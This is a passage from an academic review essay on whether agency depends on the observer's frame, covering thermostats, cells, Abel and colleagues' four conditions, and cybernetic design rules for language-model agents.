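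Kenton and colleagues object that a definition based on prediction depends only on what a system actually does, so it may admit things that are optimal by accident, like the rock in the pipe. The rock seems a poor example, because "it stays where it is" is as short a description as any goal. Their objection is stronger for a heating controller that looks up schedules its makers calculated at the factory. The list of schedules is long and "keep the house warm cheaply" is short, so comparing descriptions would favour the goal, even though the controller would follow the same list if someone turned the heater into a cooler. They also note that a system with a single yes-or-no choice has too little behaviour for a goal to summarise.

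Which verdict is better depends on what one wants to predict. A player who will face the network under the usual rules should assume that it is trying to win, but an engineer who plans to use it in a different game should not assume this.

### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame. They use four conditions, taken largely from earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each condition first requires an independent choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. The table shows how a thermostat could pass or fail the conditions.

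| Condition | A frame in which the thermostat passes | A frame in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The casing separates it from the room | It is only one part of the heating system |
| Source of action | The causal model includes how its designers chose the wiring | The causal model starts with the finished device |
| Goal | Any steady result counts as a goal | A goal must predict more than a list of reactions does |
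| Adaptation | Any change in output counts | Only a change of policy counts |

Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary question with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick held by a person can be treated as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Ashby had made the same point with a sculptor's chisel. Their argument about the source of action relies on a concession in *Discovering Agents* that the results of the adaptation test depend on which variables are in the model. For example, if the experimenter left the cheese out of the mouse's model, the algorithm would label the mouse's position as the mouse's goal.

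The most important argument about goals is that even a broken thermostat that always sends the same signal fits the goal of sending that signal, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour face the same problem in mathematical form. If a system gets a reward of zero whatever it does, every action is equally good, so this empty goal is consistent with any behaviour. Abel and colleagues conclude that we need an extra principle to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

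Abel and colleagues are right that behaviour alone leaves too many possible goals, but some choices of goal are easier to defend than others. An experimenter can open a window to refute the claim that the broken thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 °C. She can't refute the claim that it is trying to send the same signal for ever, but that goal predicts nothing more than "its output is stuck" does. The comparison in *Agents and Devices* would discard such goals, and it is one of the principles for choosing a frame that Abel and colleagues would like to see investigated. They leave open which principle is best, and offer neither a mathematical definition of frames nor a formal proof.

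Taylor complained in 1950 that the cyberneticians let the observer choose the goal. *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy* (Cummins, 2014) also describes agency as closely tied to the observer and how the observation is framed. Abel and colleagues treat this dependence as unavoidable, and their list of choices makes it easier to see where people disagree. The dispute over the Go network, for example, is about the last two rows of the table. One side asks whether a goal predicts the moves, while the other asks whether the policy would change.

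### Can an agent draw its own boundary?

The most serious objection to Abel and colleagues' argument comes from the definition they built on. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires an agent to define its own individuality and to help sustain itself by regulating its exchanges with its environment. Abel and colleagues require only a boundary, which the observer draws, so their argument already assumes much of the dependence on the observer that it is meant to prove.

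A living cell builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, whether or not anyone observes it. An observer who draws the boundary through the middle of the cell has chosen a worse frame, because neither half can sustain itself. If what sustains the cell sets the norms for its behaviour, then its goals don't depend on the observer either. A thermostat clearly doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't build or repair itself.

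Abel and colleagues could answer that somebody still has to decide that self-maintenance is what matters. That is true, but the decision is about what "agent" means, and any scientific term requires one. Once we have made it, whether a cell maintains itself is a fact about the cell. The objection to Abel and colleagues is weaker for a Go program or a company, which may pursue goals without making its own boundary in any clear sense. Self-maintenance is also an imperfect criterion, since candle flames maintain themselves but don't seem to be agents, and hunger strikers are agents who act against their own maintenance.

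It is also hard to turn into mathematics. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) reports that McGregor made this criticism in 2016 and preferred to interpret systems from outside, using Dennett's intentional stance. The paper replies that such interpretations may vary with how much agency the observer assumes.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This mostly describes what Abel's group believes and does little to refute it. A car's speed also depends on a frame, since it is different relative to the road and to a passing train, but it isn't a matter of opinion. However, physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody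 has supplied such rules for agency.

Kagan and colleagues propose their own objective condition, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for agency. A system must change how it processes information as a result of its own past activity. A thermostat doesn't, so it is not an agent, though they seem unsure how far it is from being one. They list on/off thermostats among systems that merely react, but put "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same thing, in the next class up. Their condition is a measurable version of Perry's demand for modifiable behaviour, and the same machines meet it, including the homeostat.

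### Cybernetics for AI agents

In 2026, several papers returned to cybernetics for a more practical purpose. An "AI agent" now usually means a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as running a program, reading the result and choosing again. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* argues that engineers have built these systems by trial and error, and derives design rules for them from six cybernetic principles.

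*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* uses the term feedback blindness for a fault in which a coding agent records a test failure but makes its next edit according to the old plan. The sensor works, but its reading doesn't affect the output, so there is no feedback loop. The suggested remedy is for the surrounding software to reject further edits until the agent has named the cause of the failure. Another fault is goal drift, in which the agent, after hundreds of steps, is only trying to make the current piece of code pass its test. The suggested remedy is to restate the original task every 20 to 50 steps, and to reconsider the goal or ask a person if the same requirements keep failing.

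These are sensible rules, although an engineer could arrive at them without Ashby. The paper applies the law of requisite variety less convincingly, since it requires an agent to have at least as much variety as its whole environment. Ashby's law concerns only disturbances that would lead to different outcomes, so an agent that corrects spelling needn't tell apart all the files on a computer.

In a common training method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores then guide the training of the first. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* describes the second model as a regulator of a regulator. It infers from this that work on making the scores match what people want will probably help more than the same amount of work on enlarging the model under training. This recommendation addresses Wiener's worry that the purpose we put into a machine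 may not be the one we want.

*Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots, starts from Wiener's feedback loop and repeats two limits of negative feedback, which does not guarantee stability and depends on what the machine measures. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies cybernetic terms to people who want to stay in control of AI. It borrows Ashby's idea of a regulator that keeps a system within acceptable bounds, and includes social, economic and political conditions in the environment the regulator must handle.

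### Where the target comes from

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) credits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow with making purpose something engineers could build. But Ferreira notes that feedback explains only how a system pursues a target it already has, not why it has that target rather than another, or whether it should act at all.

His example is a personal assistant that detects three things at once: a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of messages about a school event, and a sign that its user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should come first, but if the messages had been about a child on the way to hospital, they should have come first. A feedback loop could deal with any of the three once somebody had selected it, but nothing in the signals ranks them.

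Ferreira requires an agent to have perception, commitments, constraints, feedback and some capacity to weigh what matters. A household thermostat has a sensor, a feedback loop and arguably a commitment in its dial setting, but it would not qualify as an agent because it has no capacity to weigh what matters.

His claim is right about a single loop. In a hierarchy like Powers's, an assistant could have a higher loop for its user's welfare that selected between the warning and the child. But the same question then arises at the top of the hierarchy, where Powers relied on reference values set by genes. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) raises the same difficulty. It argues that a learning system whose reward comes from an engineer has norms that are "borrowed, not generated", and that attributing the reward to evolution only moves the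 problem of explaining it down a level.

An assistant's borrowed goals are what its user wants. Ferreira makes the assistant answerable to a mandate, an authorisation that the user can withdraw. The mandate specifies whom the assistant acts for, but it can't list every case in which a school message should outrank a warning from work, so the assistant has to judge those cases itself. His paper is theoretical and leaves open how well any existing system would do this.
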